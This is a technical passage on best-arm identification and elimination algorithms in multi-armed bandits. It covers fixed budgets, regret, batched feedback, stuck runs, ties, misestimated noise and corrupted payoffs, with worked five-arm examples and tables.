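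Elimination saves a lot of computation here, though it doesn't reduce the order of the number of samples. Without elimination, the algorithm must compare the leader with all K−1 rivals after every sample, which takes on the order of K/ε² calculations in total. If it can delete the poor arms early, it needs only about K + 1/ε² calculations.

Tirinzoni and Degenne measured the effect on a larger, randomly generated problem with 50 arms and 20 features, running each algorithm 100 times with δ = 0.01. LinGapE, LinGame, Frank-Wolfe Sampling and Lazy Track-and-Stop are adaptive rules for linear payoffs. XY-Adaptive and RAGE are elimination algorithms that update their sampling plans only occasionally.

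| Algorithm | Samples without elimination | With elimination in stopping | With elimination in stopping and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinGapE | 33,200 | 33,100 | 29,900 |
| LinGame | 45,300 | 43,700 | 32,500 |
| Frank-Wolfe Sampling | 42,300 | 42,300 | 32,600 |
| Lazy Track-and-Stop | 76,300 | 74,100 | 64,500 |
| Ideal shares, known in advance | 56,400 | 55,400 | – |
| XY-Adaptive | – | – | 87,100 |
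| RAGE | – | – | 106,900 |

Using elimination only in the stopping test reduced the number of samples by at most 4 per cent. Using it to choose samples as well reduced LinGame's total by 28 per cent, a difference too large to be due to chance. The reductions for Frank-Wolfe Sampling and Lazy Track-and-Stop are less certain because their stopping times varied widely between runs.

Sampling in the ideal shares took more samples than three of the adaptive rules, even though the shares were computed from the true means. Those shares are optimal only as δ goes to zero. At δ = 0.01, so many samples went to the hardest comparison that some easier ones took longer to settle.

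RAGE needed more than three times as many samples as LinGame with elimination, but its computation took only about 0.02 milliseconds per sample, compared with 0.18 for LinGame. Over a whole run, RAGE spent about 2 seconds on computation and LinGame about 6. RAGE would finish first only if collecting each sample took less than about 0.05 milliseconds, which is possible in a fast simulation but not in a trial with patients or customers.

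## Fixed budgets, batches and payoffs earned while sampling

The sampling rules in the previous section run until a test identifies the answer, but many experiments have to end sooner. A phone about to place a call, for example, can test the available radio channels only a few times before it must pick one. With so few samples, a procedure that waits for confidence intervals to separate may finish without eliminating any arms, in which case it does no better than equal sampling. Algorithms for fixed budgets therefore drop the lowest-ranked arms on a schedule. When payoffs count during sampling, the separation test is useful again, but with a much smaller δ. When results arrive in batches, the procedure can drop arms only between batches.

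### Dropping the lowest arm on a schedule

Audibert, Bubeck and Munos, in *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2010), give the phone example and propose an algorithm named Successive Rejects. It splits a budget of n samples into K−1 phases and drops one arm at the end of each. Let L = 1/2 + (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K). Phase k works as follows:

1. Sample the active arms equally until each has n_k = (n−K) / (L·(K+1−k)) samples in total, rounded up.
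2. Drop the arm with the lowest empirical mean, choosing at random if several tie for last place.

The algorithm returns the arm left after the last phase. Since K+1−k arms are active in phase k, an arm's sample count is inversely proportional to the number of arms still active. The algorithm needs only n and K as inputs. It uses no confidence radius, so the user needn't know the range or scale of the payoffs.

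For the five arms and 1,000 samples, L is about 1.783 and the schedule is:

| Phase | Active arms | New samples of each | Total samples of each | Budget used so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 112 | 112 | 560 |
| 2 | 4 | 28 | 140 | 672 |
| 3 | 3 | 46 | 186 | 810 |
| 4 | 2 | 93 | 279 | 996 |

To bound the error, let Δ_(i) be the gap of the i-th best arm. Suppose the algorithm drops the best arm at the end of phase k. It has dropped only k−1 arms before, so at least one of the k worst arms is still active, and the best arm's empirical mean is no higher than that arm's. For a rival with gap Δ, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to exp(−n_k·Δ²). Adding up the possible rivals and phases gives

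error probability ≤ (K(K−1)/2)·exp( −(n−K) / (L·H₂) ), where H₂ is the largest value of i/Δ_(i)² for i = 2, …, K.

In the example, H₂ is 200 and the bound on the error probability is 0.61, which is almost useless. The bound is loose mostly because it treats every comparison as if it were the hardest one. Adding up the separate terms with each rival's own gap gives 0.061, nearly all of it from the last comparison, which is between arms 1 and 2. The true error probability is only about 0.0004.

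*On Best-Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget in Non-Parametric Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barrier, Garivier and Stoltz, 2022) sharpens the analysis by using the payoff distributions instead of the gaps. For 0/1 payoffs, it replaces Δ_i² with the smallest value of kl(x, μ_i) + kl(x, μ_1) over all x between the two means. For arms 1 and 2 this is 0.0202, about twice the squared gap of 0.01, and the bound on the last comparison drops from 0.061 to 0.0036. The arguments of kl are in the opposite order from those in the fixed-confidence bounds, so the two settings have slightly different measures of difficulty. According to *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014), a fixed budget can be the easier of the two. For arms 1 and 2 with equal sampling, the difference is only about 1 per cent.

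Audibert and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error probability of any procedure with 0/1 payoffs, even one that knows the list of means but not which arm has which. If all the means lie between p and 1−p, the error probability for some order of the arms is at least about exp(−5n/(p(1−p)H₂)) for large n. Apart from constants, this exponent differs from that of Successive Rejects by the factor L, which grows like ln K. Barrier and colleagues knew of no strategy with matching upper and lower bounds, even for simple families of payoffs.

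### Halving the field

Sequential Halving, which Karnin and colleagues introduced in 2013, eliminates more arms at a time, in fewer rounds. It splits the budget equally among ⌈log₂K⌉ rounds. In each round it samples the active arms equally often, then keeps the half with the highest empirical means, rounding up. The error probability is at most 3·log₂K·exp(−n/(8·H₂·log₂K)), which again depends on H₂ and loses a factor of order ln K in the exponent.

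With five arms and 1,000 samples, there are three rounds. The first takes 66 samples of each arm and keeps three arms, the second takes 111 more of each and keeps two, and the third takes 166 more of each. The final comparison uses 343 samples of each arm if the algorithm reuses samples from earlier rounds, or 166 if it discards them to make the proof simpler.

The table compares these schedules with equal sampling and with successive elimination at δ = 0.05, cut off after 1,000 samples. The error rates use a normal approximation, and the elimination rows assume that the algorithm drops each arm when it would if every sample mean equaled the true mean.

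| Rule | Samples of arms 1 and 2 (each) | Wrong answers per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential Halving, current round only | 166 | 50 |
| Equal sampling | 200 | 23 |
| Elimination, union-bound radius | 237 | 10 |
| Successive Rejects | 279 | 4 |
| Sequential Halving, old samples reused | 343 | 1 |
| Elimination, normal-mixture radius | 369 | 0.6 |

Waiting for separation can therefore work better than dropping by rank. Here the three poor arms are easy to recognise, and elimination with narrow intervals drops them sooner than either schedule. Dropping by rank does better when the budget is too small for the intervals to separate. With 150 samples, even the narrow intervals would usually drop nothing, so elimination would take 30 samples of each arm and choose wrongly in about 14 runs out of 100. Successive Rejects would take 41 samples of each of the last two arms and choose wrongly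 in about 10 runs out of 100.

Audibert and colleagues tested Successive Rejects on seven problems with 4 to 30 arms and 0/1 payoffs, with budgets close to the sum of 1/Δ_i². It did substantially better than equal sampling and Hoeffding races on all of them. A UCB rule that re-estimated the problem's difficulty while sampling did better still, though it has no proven guarantee. They suggest that Successive Rejects is too static, because it keeps sampling an arm until the end of the phase even when that arm is clearly the next to be eliminated.

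### What a drop by rank doesn't prove

Confidence-interval separation rules an arm out at the chosen error level, whereas dropping an arm by rank shows only that it had the lowest sample mean at a scheduled time. Suppose one of five arms has a mean of 0.51 and the other four have means of 0.50. Successive Rejects drops an arm after sampling each one 112 times, and in about 15 per cent of runs it drops the best one. A separation test would almost always keep all five at that point.

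The error bounds don't fill this gap, because they depend on H₂, which the experimenter doesn't know. Successive Rejects returns a single arm whether the last two empirical means are 0.9 and 0.5 or 0.81 and 0.80, and its bound is the same in both cases.

An experimenter can recover part of the guarantee by applying a separation test to the same data. Because the schedule fixes the sample counts in advance, the intervals have to cover only four looks at each of five arms. With δ = 0.05 split evenly across these 20 looks, an arm is separated from the leader if it trails by 0.35 after phase 1, 0.31 after phase 2 or 0.27 after phase 3. With exact means, arms 5, 4 and 3 all pass this test when they are dropped, so the experimenter can report with 95 per cent confidence that the best arm is arm 1 or arm 2. The final choice between those two can't be reported with the same confidence, because they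 have 279 samples each and even the single-look test of their difference needs 438.

### When every sample earns a payoff

If payoffs count, the loss from a wrong elimination continues for the rest of the experiment. Suppose the five-arm experiment lasts for T = 100,000 samples. Eliminating arm 1 in favor of arm 2 could reduce the total payoff by nearly 0.1 × 100,000 = 10,000, and a procedure that did this with probability 0.05 would lose about 500 on average from such mistakes alone. δ should therefore be smaller in longer experiments, and is usually set to about 1/T.

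This choice leads to a short regret bound for elimination:

1. Give each of the K arms and at most T looks an equal share of δ = 1/T. The radius after t samples is then r_t = √( ln(2KT²) / (2t) ).
2. The good event fails with probability at most 1/T. The regret can't exceed T, so failures add at most 1 to the average.
3. On the good event, arm i leaves by the first round in which 4r_t ≤ Δ_i, as in the proof for successive elimination. It therefore has at most 8·ln(2KT²)/Δ_i² + 1 samples.
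4. Multiplying each arm's count by Δ_i and adding over the inferior arms gives

average regret ≤ 1 + Σ ( Δ_i + 8·ln(2KT²)/Δ_i ).

If K is no larger than T, this is of order Σ ln(T)/Δ_i. An arm's sample count grows like 1/Δ_i², but each sample loses only Δ_i on average, so the arm's regret grows like 1/Δ_i. When a gap is so small that the experiment ends before separation, the arm's regret is at most Δ_i times its sample count. Balancing the bounds for small and large gaps shows that total regret is at most of order √(KT·ln T), whatever the arms' means.

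If the sample means in the example equalled the true means, arms 5, 4, 3 and 2 would be sampled about 141, 317, 563 and 5,066 times before being eliminated. The total regret would be about 890, of which arm 2 contributes 507, and the bound is about 3,550. Sampling all five arms equally to the end would give a regret of 28,000.

### Accepting more risk on closer arms

An error probability of 1/T for every comparison is stricter than necessary. Mistaking a rival with gap Δ for the best arm adds at most ΔT regret, so an error probability of 1/(TΔ²) adds at most 1/Δ to the average regret. Exploring the arm already adds regret of at least that order. The error probability can therefore be larger for a close rival than for a distant one, but the gaps are unknown.

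Auer and Ortner (2011), in *UCB Revisited*, solve this by guessing. Despite its name, their Improved UCB algorithm is an elimination procedure. It starts with the guess g = 1 and repeats these steps until one arm is left or the samples run out:

1. Sample the active arms until each has 2·ln(Tg²)/g² samples in total, rounded up.
2. Drop every arm whose interval lies below that of another active arm, with radius √( ln(Tg²) / (2t) ), where t is the number of samples of each arm.
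3. Halve g.

The algorithm takes enough samples to make the confidence radius at most g/2, where g is its current guess at the gap, so it usually eliminates an arm by the time g falls below half that arm's gap. It stops halving g when Tg² would become too small for the formula to be useful. Its regret is of order Σ ln(TΔ_i²)/Δ_i. With T = 100,000, ln T is 11.5, while ln(TΔ_i²) is 6.9 for a gap of 0.1 and 2.3 for a gap of 0.01.

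In the five-arm example with exact means, the algorithm eliminates arm 5 after 82 samples, arms 3 and 4 after 280 each, and arm 2 after 3,056. The regret is about 550, compared with 890 above. The permitted error probability of a one-sided interval rises from 1 in 100,000 in the first round to about 1 in 390 in the fifth, when the algorithm eliminates arm 2. This looser error limit suits an experimenter who wants payoffs, but not one who has to certify the winner at the 1/T level.

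The algorithm needs T in advance. If nobody knows how long the experiment will last, Auer and Ortner run it for an assumed 2 samples, then restart it with 4, 16, 256 and so on, squaring the length each time. The regret stays of the same order, but the constant in the main term of their bound grows from 32 to 258.

### The cost of committing

Once one arm is left, elimination chooses it for the rest of the experiment. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, prove that the regret of this plan is twice the lowest possible in long experiments with two arms whose rewards are normally distributed. A company follows such a plan when it tests two website layouts equally and then shows the winner for the rest of the month.

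The factor comes from the difference between knowing both means roughly and knowing one of them almost exactly. Suppose the payoffs have variance 1. Any strategy with low regret on every pair of means needs a log-likelihood ratio of about ln T against each alternative in which the other arm is better. With less evidence, it would settle on the wrong arm too often under either the true means or the alternative.

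- **Explore, then commit.** The strategy has equally many samples of both arms when it makes its final choice. As in the fixed-confidence bound for two normal arms, the hardest alternative gives both arms the same mean, halfway between the true ones. Each pair of samples adds Δ²/4 to the evidence against it, so exploration takes 4·ln(T)/Δ² pairs. Each pair loses Δ, for a regret of 4·ln(T)/Δ.
- **Keep adapting.** UCB chooses the better arm nearly all the time, which loses nothing and fixes that arm's mean precisely. The alternative must then raise the worse arm's mean by the full gap. Each sample of the worse arm adds Δ²/2, so 2·ln(T)/Δ² samples are enough, and the regret is 2·ln(T)/Δ.

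Garivier and colleagues also analyze the case where the gap Δ is known. The table gives the smallest possible regret for long experiments as a multiple of ln(T)/Δ.

| Gap | Fixed number of samples, then commit | Explore until a test stops, then commit | Keep adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Unknown | No workable number | 4 | 2 |

The comparison assumes that exploration samples the two arms equally. Balsubramani notes, in restating the theorem, that without this assumption a UCB rule that never stopped exploring would count as explore-then-commit, and the difference would disappear.

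For arms 1 and 2 of the example, the same calculation with 0/1 payoffs gives a factor of about 2.2. At T = 100,000 the leading terms are about 58 for committing and 26 for adapting. Both are far below the 507 that arm 2 contributes under elimination with Hoeffding intervals, so sharper intervals would help much more than giving up the final commitment.

Short experiments can favour committing. In simulations with a gap of 0.2, Garivier and colleagues found that exploring until a stopping test was met and then committing did very well at first. It fell behind only when TΔ² was much larger than 10, or well over 250 samples. The factor may also shrink with more arms. If the K−1 rivals are equally bad and exploration uses the ideal shares of the previous section, the factor is at most 1 + 1/√(K−1), or 1.5 for five arms. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the worst case is two good arms far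 above the rest, where the factor is close to 2.

A second round of exploration removes the factor for two arms. The algorithm in *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) explores both arms, commits to the leader for a while, then explores again before the final commitment. The first commitment provides many samples of the leader with little regret, so the second exploration can compare the other arm with an accurate estimate of the leader's mean.

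### Results that arrive in batches

A clinic may treat a group of patients at the same time and see their results together. It can use those results to plan for the next group, but it can't change the plan for a group already under way. This is awkward for UCB, which may change its choice after every payoff. Successive elimination needs at most K−1 changes of plan and samples the active arms equally in between.

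Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, turn elimination into a procedure with M batches. In each of the first M−1 batches, it samples the active arms equally. At the end of the batch, it drops every arm whose empirical mean trails the leader's by at least

√( γ·ln(TK) / τ ),

where τ is the number of samples of each active arm so far and γ is at least 12 for normal payoffs with variance 1. In the last batch it samples only the current leader.

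The best batch lengths depend on which kind of regret the algorithm should minimize. To keep regret low for given gaps, each batch should end after T^(1/M) times as many total samples as the previous one. With T = 100,000 and five batches, the batches end at 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret is then at most of order K·T^(1/M)/Δ_min, where Δ_min is the smallest nonzero gap. The factor T^(1/M) is 10 for five batches and about 2.6 for twelve, and it stays constant as T grows if the number of batches is proportional to ln T.

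To protect against the worst possible gaps, the early batches should be longer. The end of each batch is then proportional to the square root of the previous end, with a constant that makes the last batch finish at T. The regret is of order √K·T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))), again apart from logarithmic factors. For T = 100,000, the power of T falls quickly towards √T, which is 316:

| Batches | Power of T in the worst-case regret |
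|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2,154 |
| 3 | 720 |
| 4 | 464 |
| 5 | 381 |

A number of batches proportional to ln ln T is therefore enough in the worst case. Gao and colleagues prove that this order is also necessary, and that low regret for given gaps requires at least order ln T / ln ln T batches. Choosing the batch lengths in response to the payoffs improves these results by at most logarithmic factors.

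In the five-arm example, waiting until the end of a batch to remove arms increases regret. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the margin can be half as large, since their scale is at most 1/2. Suppose batches end after 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 total samples. If every sample mean equaled the true mean, arm 5 would be removed after 200 samples of it, and arms 3 and 4 after 2,450 each. Arm 2 also has 2,450 samples when the last batch starts, and the procedure then commits to arm 1. The regret is about 2,080, compared with 690 when the same margin is checked after every round. Arms 3 and 4 cause most of the increase. After 1,000 total samples, one narrowly misses the margin for removal and the other falls well short, so both stay until the next check, 9,000 total samples later.

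The bound of Gao and colleagues uses the smallest gap for every arm. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) replaces K/Δ_min with Σ 1/Δ_i, which reduces this part of the bound from 50 to 17.5 in the example.

### When someone else sets the batches

An experimenter can't always choose the batch lengths. A trial may release its results at irregular review dates, and a distributed system may synchronise its logs only when it has a connection. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, let an adversary choose the lengths. They measure the difficulty by α, the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of samples before it. The first batch has no samples before it, so its length is divided by 1. If 1,000 samples precede a batch of 20,000, α is at least 20.

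Their algorithm samples the active arms in rotation without knowing when the next results will come. When they arrive, it checks whether the samples since its last elimination test number at least twice as many as those between the two tests before. If not, it merges the new results with the next batch. Otherwise, it drops every arm that trails the leader by at least

√( γ·ln(KT) / S ),

where S is the number of samples per active arm so far and γ is a sufficiently large constant. This is essentially the margin of Gao and colleagues. Merging limits the number of tests to order ln T and increases α by at most a constant factor.

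The regret is at most of order α²·ln(KT)·Σ 1/Δ_i. One factor of α comes from the length of a batch relative to the evidence gathered before it. The other arises because the previous test may have dropped most of the arms. The few left then share a long batch, so each gets many more samples than the evidence at that test justified. When batches grow at a steady rate, α is a constant and the procedure loses little compared with updating continually.

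Qiao and Wu also prove that regret of order α^(3/2)·Σ 1/Δ_i is unavoidable on some problems. They hide two nearly tied good arms among K arms and use batches of K, K² and K³ samples. The first batch is too short to find the pair, so the second must spread its samples over many arms. Each good arm then has only about K samples before the last batch, too few to detect a gap of order 1/√K, and choosing the wrong one for that batch adds regret of order K^(5/2). The exact power of α is unknown but lies between 3/2 and 2. In the worst case over all gaps, the regret is of order √(αKT) up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible order for some batch schedules.

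Feedback can also be scarce within each batch. *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) studies a sensor that takes B samples per batch but can return only one yes-or-no answer. In most batches, the sensor samples one arm B times and reports whether the average exceeds a threshold set by the learner. The learner uses a series of thresholds to locate the arm's mean, and drops arms that trail by more than twice the confidence width. When batches are long, exploring a doubtful arm for a whole batch may waste samples. One version of the algorithm therefore first finds a safe arm, whose mean is not far below the best, and uses it for the samples in a batch that exploration doesn't need.

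### Which rule for which aim

The choice depends on what the experiment has to deliver and on who controls its length.

| Aim or constraint | Suitable rule | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Name the best arm at a stated error level | Separation test, until one arm is left | No limit on samples if arms tie |
| Choose well from a small fixed budget | Successive Rejects, or Sequential Halving with old samples reused | No error level attaches to the choice |
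| Choose from a fixed budget and justify each drop | Separation test with a cap on samples, then return the leader | Report all the survivors |
| Earn payoffs over a known number of samples, with few changes of plan | Improved UCB, or elimination with δ near 1/T | Up to about twice the lowest regret in long experiments, even with ideal intervals |
| Earn payoffs over a long period, with updates after every sample | UCB | Poor evidence about the inferior arms |
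| Results in batches of the experimenter's choosing | Batched elimination, with each batch several times longer than the last | A long batch can keep a poor arm active |
| Results at dates set by others | Batched elimination with merging | A batch much longer than all the earlier ones together |

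## How elimination goes wrong and what repairs it

Elimination is permanent, so an algorithm that drops the best arm never takes the samples that could reveal the mistake. Valid intervals keep the probability of this mistake at or below δ. But δ doesn't limit how long the run lasts afterward, and the bound may not hold if the payoffs violate the assumptions behind the intervals. Some failures, such as a run that won't end, are easy to see, but others don't show up in the data, such as an improvement in an arm already dropped.

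### Runs that never end

In the five-arm example, eliminating arm 1 would quickly lead to a wrong answer. Arms 2 and 3 differ by 0.2, so the algorithm would select arm 2 after about 979 rounds instead of the usual 4,527. If arms 2 and 3 both had a mean of 0.8, there would be no difference to detect, and the run could go on for ever.

In *Fixing the Loose Brake*, Balagopalan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) observed this failure in simulations. They ran successive elimination 1,000 times on three arms with normal payoffs of variance 1 and means of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. They set δ = 0.01 and cut off each run at 30,000 samples. Every unfinished run had already dropped the best arm. When they raised the limit to a million samples, most such runs still didn't finish.

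They also prove that the algorithm has a positive probability of never stopping. Let b be the confidence radius after one sample, which is about 3.4 here. Suppose arm 1's first payoff is at least 3b below 0.9, while the averages of arms 2 and 3 always stay within their radii of 0.9. The algorithm then drops arm 1 after one sample of each arm. The intervals of arms 2 and 3 always contain 0.9, so they always overlap and the algorithm never stops. The arms' payoffs are independent, so the probabilities of these events multiply, and the product is at least of order δ^118.

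At δ = 0.01 this bound is about 10^(−299), which greatly understates the risk. It counts only losses in the first round, and it requires arm 1's payoff to be three radii too low, although trailing a rival by two radii is enough. It also uses an inequality for the normal distribution whose exponent is seven times too large. The exact probability that arm 1 trails a rival by two radii after one sample is about one in a million, and it shrinks roughly like δ² instead of δ^118.

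A failure that happens once in a million runs would not normally appear in 1,000 simulations. It probably appeared because the printed algorithm drops an arm that trails by one radius, whereas the proof uses two. With two radii, a typical run would need about 62,000 samples, so nearly all the runs would have reached the 30,000-sample limit with the best arm still active. With one radius, the probability of losing the best arm is on the order of 1 per cent. The experiment therefore exaggerates the danger for a correctly built procedure, but it shows what happens when the margin is too narrow.

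When the best arm has been wrongly eliminated, the visible sign is that the run lasts much longer than expected while the surviving arms' averages stay close together. An ordinary near-tie looks the same. To tell them apart, the experimenter can take fresh samples of the dropped arms and check whether any now beats the survivors.

### Ways to make every run stop

A tolerance ε ends the run once the leader is within ε of the other survivors. But if the run has eliminated the best arm, the arm it returns may be worse by much more than ε. The run can also be long, because tied survivors need on the order of K/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. In simulations by Balagopalan and colleagues, some runs with a tolerance of 0.01 or 0.03 took more than 30,000 samples, and the longest took about 600,000.

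Two proposed algorithms have a probability of still running after T samples that falls exponentially in T, apart from logarithmic factors. The usual guarantee is weaker because it uses the same δ to bound the probability of a wrong answer and the probability of an overlong run. An experimenter might accept a 5 per cent risk of a wrong answer but want to be 99.9 per cent sure of finishing on time.

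One algorithm repeats Sequential Halving, doubling the budget each time. Every repetition starts with all the arms, so a bad elimination lasts only one repetition. The algorithm stops when the winner's confidence interval lies above all the others. In tests with 8 and 16 arms, it took longer than LUCB and a top-two rule, even when it reused old samples.

The other algorithm, BrakeBooster, can use any fixed-confidence procedure, including successive elimination. It runs the procedure several times independently, with a limit on samples for each run. If more than half of the runs reach the limit, it discards them all and tries again with various combinations of more runs and higher limits. Otherwise, it returns the arm that the most finished runs chose. A single run may get stuck, but in a large group of runs, more than half are very unlikely to get stuck.

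The vote also allows each run to be less reliable than the final answer, with an error probability of up to about 0.034 however small the overall δ is. For an overall δ of 0.05 and an error probability of 0.01 per run, BrakeBooster starts with seven runs. In a test with means of 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, all 1,000 trials finished within a million samples. The share of finished trials caught up with that of plain successive elimination at about 50,000 samples. Balagopalan and colleagues acknowledge that restarting makes both algorithms less practical.

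*Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that checks whether it has eliminated the best arm. For each past round, the algorithm keeps an upper bound γ on the probability that the best arm was eliminated in that round. Once γ times the total number of samples so far exceeds the number taken by the end of that round, the algorithm resamples the arms eliminated in that round. Each further check uses a smaller γ and more samples. If an eliminated arm now looks better than the current leader, the algorithm stops and returns a random arm from those that remain.

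This makes the expected number of samples finite, but it doesn't recover the best arm or end a stuck run quickly. With the printed constants, five arms and δ = 0.05, the earliest possible check comes after about 4.6 billion samples. In practice, it is better to set a sample limit in advance and, if the run reaches it, either report all the surviving arms or restart with fresh data. The error probabilities of the first run and the restart should add up to at most δ.

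Algorithms that never drop an arm can also stall. Balagopalan and colleagues prove this for KL-LUCB, a variant of LUCB whose confidence radius for each arm depends only on that arm's own sample count. If the best arm's first payoff is very low, the upper end of its confidence interval may stay below those of two tied rivals, so the algorithm never samples it again. For the original LUCB, the probability of still running after T samples is provably at most 4δ/T² once T is large enough.

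### Arms that are equally good

A tie for best can keep the algorithm running even when it makes no mistake. If arm 2 in the five-arm example also had a mean of 0.9, the algorithm would drop arm 3 around round 395 and then sample arms 1 and 2 indefinitely. As the confidence radius shrinks, the experimenter would see the gap between their sample means shrink too, and perhaps see the leading arm switch.

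Truong (2025), in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima*, changes the stopping rule of Track-and-Stop so that any of the tied arms is an acceptable answer. For each arm outside a group of M leaders, the new test measures how well the data fit the possibility that this arm is at least as good as every leader. Truong's lower bound on the number of samples treats tied arms as one arm with pooled samples, so exact duplicates do not increase it. In the modified example, a rule of this kind could stop once it had ruled out arm 3.

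The lower bound applies only to problems in which exactly M arms tie for best. Without such an assumption, no procedure can reliably stop on a tie and still identify the best arm for every set of means, because no finite amount of data is enough to distinguish a tie from a very small gap. Accepting any arm within a fixed tolerance of the best avoids this problem.

Another option is to let the experiment end without a recommendation. *Bayesian Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* sets separate limits on the probability of recommending a wrong arm, δ, and on the probability of abstaining, α. Both are averages over a known prior distribution of means. The procedure works in three steps:

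1. Sample all the arms equally and look for a lead above a threshold. If there is none, halve the threshold and try again with more samples, down to a preset minimum.
2. When a clear lead appears, estimate how hard it would be to confirm. Give up if it would take too many samples.
3. Otherwise, take a fresh batch, divided among the arms in the estimated ideal shares, and recommend the leader if it beats every rival by a set margin. If it doesn't, give up.

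When the procedure gives up, it abstains with probability α/(α+δ) and otherwise returns the last leader. These occasional guesses use up the permitted error probability and keep the probability of abstaining within α. Each run has a fixed maximum length, so it ends even if there is a tie.

The saving comes from giving up on the closest comparisons. Let κ be the prior density of the gap between the top two arms at zero, so the probability of a small gap below x is about κx. Giving up on a fraction α + δ of problems means giving up when the gap is below about x = (α+δ)/κ. The number of samples needed for a gap g is proportional to 1/g², and its average over the remaining problems is about κ/x, or κ²/(α+δ). Including the evidence needed for confirmation, the total is of order

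(κ²/(α+δ))·( 1 + ln((α+δ)/δ) ).

With δ = 0.01, this is 100κ² if abstention is not allowed and 33κ² with α = 0.09. An experimenter without a trustworthy prior can't use these guarantees, but can still limit the number of samples and report a tie as unresolved.

### A noise scale that is too small

When payoffs have no known range, the radius of the confidence interval depends on an assumed standard deviation. For normal payoffs with true standard deviation σ, the probability that an interval of radius r misses the true mean after t samples is roughly exp(−tr²/(2σ²)). If the experimenter assumes half the true σ, the radius halves and the exponent shrinks to a quarter of its size, so the error probability rises to roughly its fourth root.

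The table shows the effect on a single normal interval and on a two-arm sequential test with a smallest gap that matters. For the sequential test, the figures are the upper bounds that the proof still gives.

| Intended error probability | Single interval with σ halved | Sequential test with σ halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.000001 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

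With continual checking, the union bound no longer gives any guarantee, because the error bound for look t is proportional to 1/√t instead of 1/t² and its sum over all looks is infinite. Most of the extra errors come early. For a single arm with an intended error probability of 0.05 over the whole run, the first interval alone misses the true mean about 15 per cent of the time.

Using a margin of one radius instead of two has the same effect as halving the noise scale σ, so the stuck runs in Balagopalan and colleagues' simulations also show the damage that underestimating σ can do.

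A small pilot study can easily produce such an underestimate. With five normally distributed samples, the estimated standard deviation is less than half the true value about 9 per cent of the time. With ten, this happens about 1.3 per cent of the time. Rare large payoffs make the problem worse, since a pilot may not contain any.

If the payoffs from some arm have a larger standard deviation than assumed, that is a sign during the run that the confidence intervals are too narrow. Eliminating arms after about a quarter of the expected number of samples is another. Intervals based on a known payoff range, or intervals that adapt to the variance, avoid this problem.

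An experimenter who discovers late that σ was set too low can keep the data, recompute every radius with a safe σ, restore the arms that are not separated under the wider intervals, and resume sampling. Intervals that are valid at all times remain valid after this interruption. The new σ should be a defensible upper limit rather than the smallest value that preserves the original result.

### Payoffs that change after elimination

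Suppose arm 5's mean rises from 0.3 to 1.0 just after the algorithm drops it in round 82. Arm 5 is now the best arm, but the algorithm no longer samples it. A change in a surviving arm's mean can show up in its successive confidence intervals, but the algorithm can detect an improvement in a dropped arm only by sampling it again.

Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, schedule such replays for an experiment in which every payoff counts. Their algorithm, META, works in episodes:

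1. Start with all the arms, pick among the active ones at random, and drop any that have done much worse than another arm over some stretch of rounds.
2. From time to time, bring back every arm for a replay of m rounds, where m is a power of two. After s rounds of the episode, a replay of length m starts with probability 1/√(ms).
3. Keep a master list of arms that have not done badly at any time in the episode, including during replays. When the list is empty, start a new episode.

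A replay of length m can detect a change of about 1/√m, so small changes need long replays. An episode of M rounds has about 2√(M/m) scheduled replays of length m. For M = 100,000, that is about 56 replays of 128 rounds and 7 of 8,192 rounds. Each replay adds regret of order √(Km), apart from logarithmic factors, so all the replays of one length together add about √(KM). Elimination has worst-case regret of the same order when the means never change.

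META ignores changes that do little harm. An arm becomes unsafe when its total loss over some stretch of n rounds, compared with the best arm in each round, reaches about √(Kn). With five arms, a loss of 0.1 per round makes an arm unsafe after about 500 rounds. A change in the best arm requires a restart only when no safe arm is left. If L changes require a restart in T rounds, the regret is at most of order √((L+1)KT) times a power of ln T, and the algorithm doesn't need L as an input.

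This guarantee covers the payoffs earned, not whether the best arm is identified at the end. To make a final choice, the experimenter can sample every arm again in a closing block, including the dropped ones, and compare them using only the new data. Arms that are still poor need little rechecking, since a few dozen samples of each arm are usually enough to confirm a gap of 0.6.

Changes that affect every arm equally, such as a seasonal rise in clicks, do less harm. Successive elimination samples all active arms in the same rounds, so a common change cancels out of the differences between their averages. It doesn't cancel when someone compares an active arm's latest average with a dropped arm's old average.

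### Corrupted samples

A few false payoffs at the start can be enough to eliminate the best arm. With the union-bound radius, the five-arm procedure can drop an arm as early as round 25. Suppose an attacker makes all of arm 1's payoffs 0 and all of arm 2's payoffs 1 in those 25 rounds. Some already have those values, so the attacker has to change only about 28 payoffs, or about 0.3 per cent of the samples in a typical run.

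*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* protects against a limited number of false payoffs by running about log₂ T copies of elimination, called layers. In each round, the algorithm picks a layer at random, choosing layer ℓ about once every 2^ℓ rounds. If an attacker corrupts C payoffs, a layer chosen once every C rounds receives about one of them on average. *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions* (2023), which extends the method to a continuous range of options, bounds the corruption in such a layer by order ln(T/δ) with high probability. Each layer can therefore use a confidence radius only slightly wider than usual, and the algorithm doesn't need to know C.

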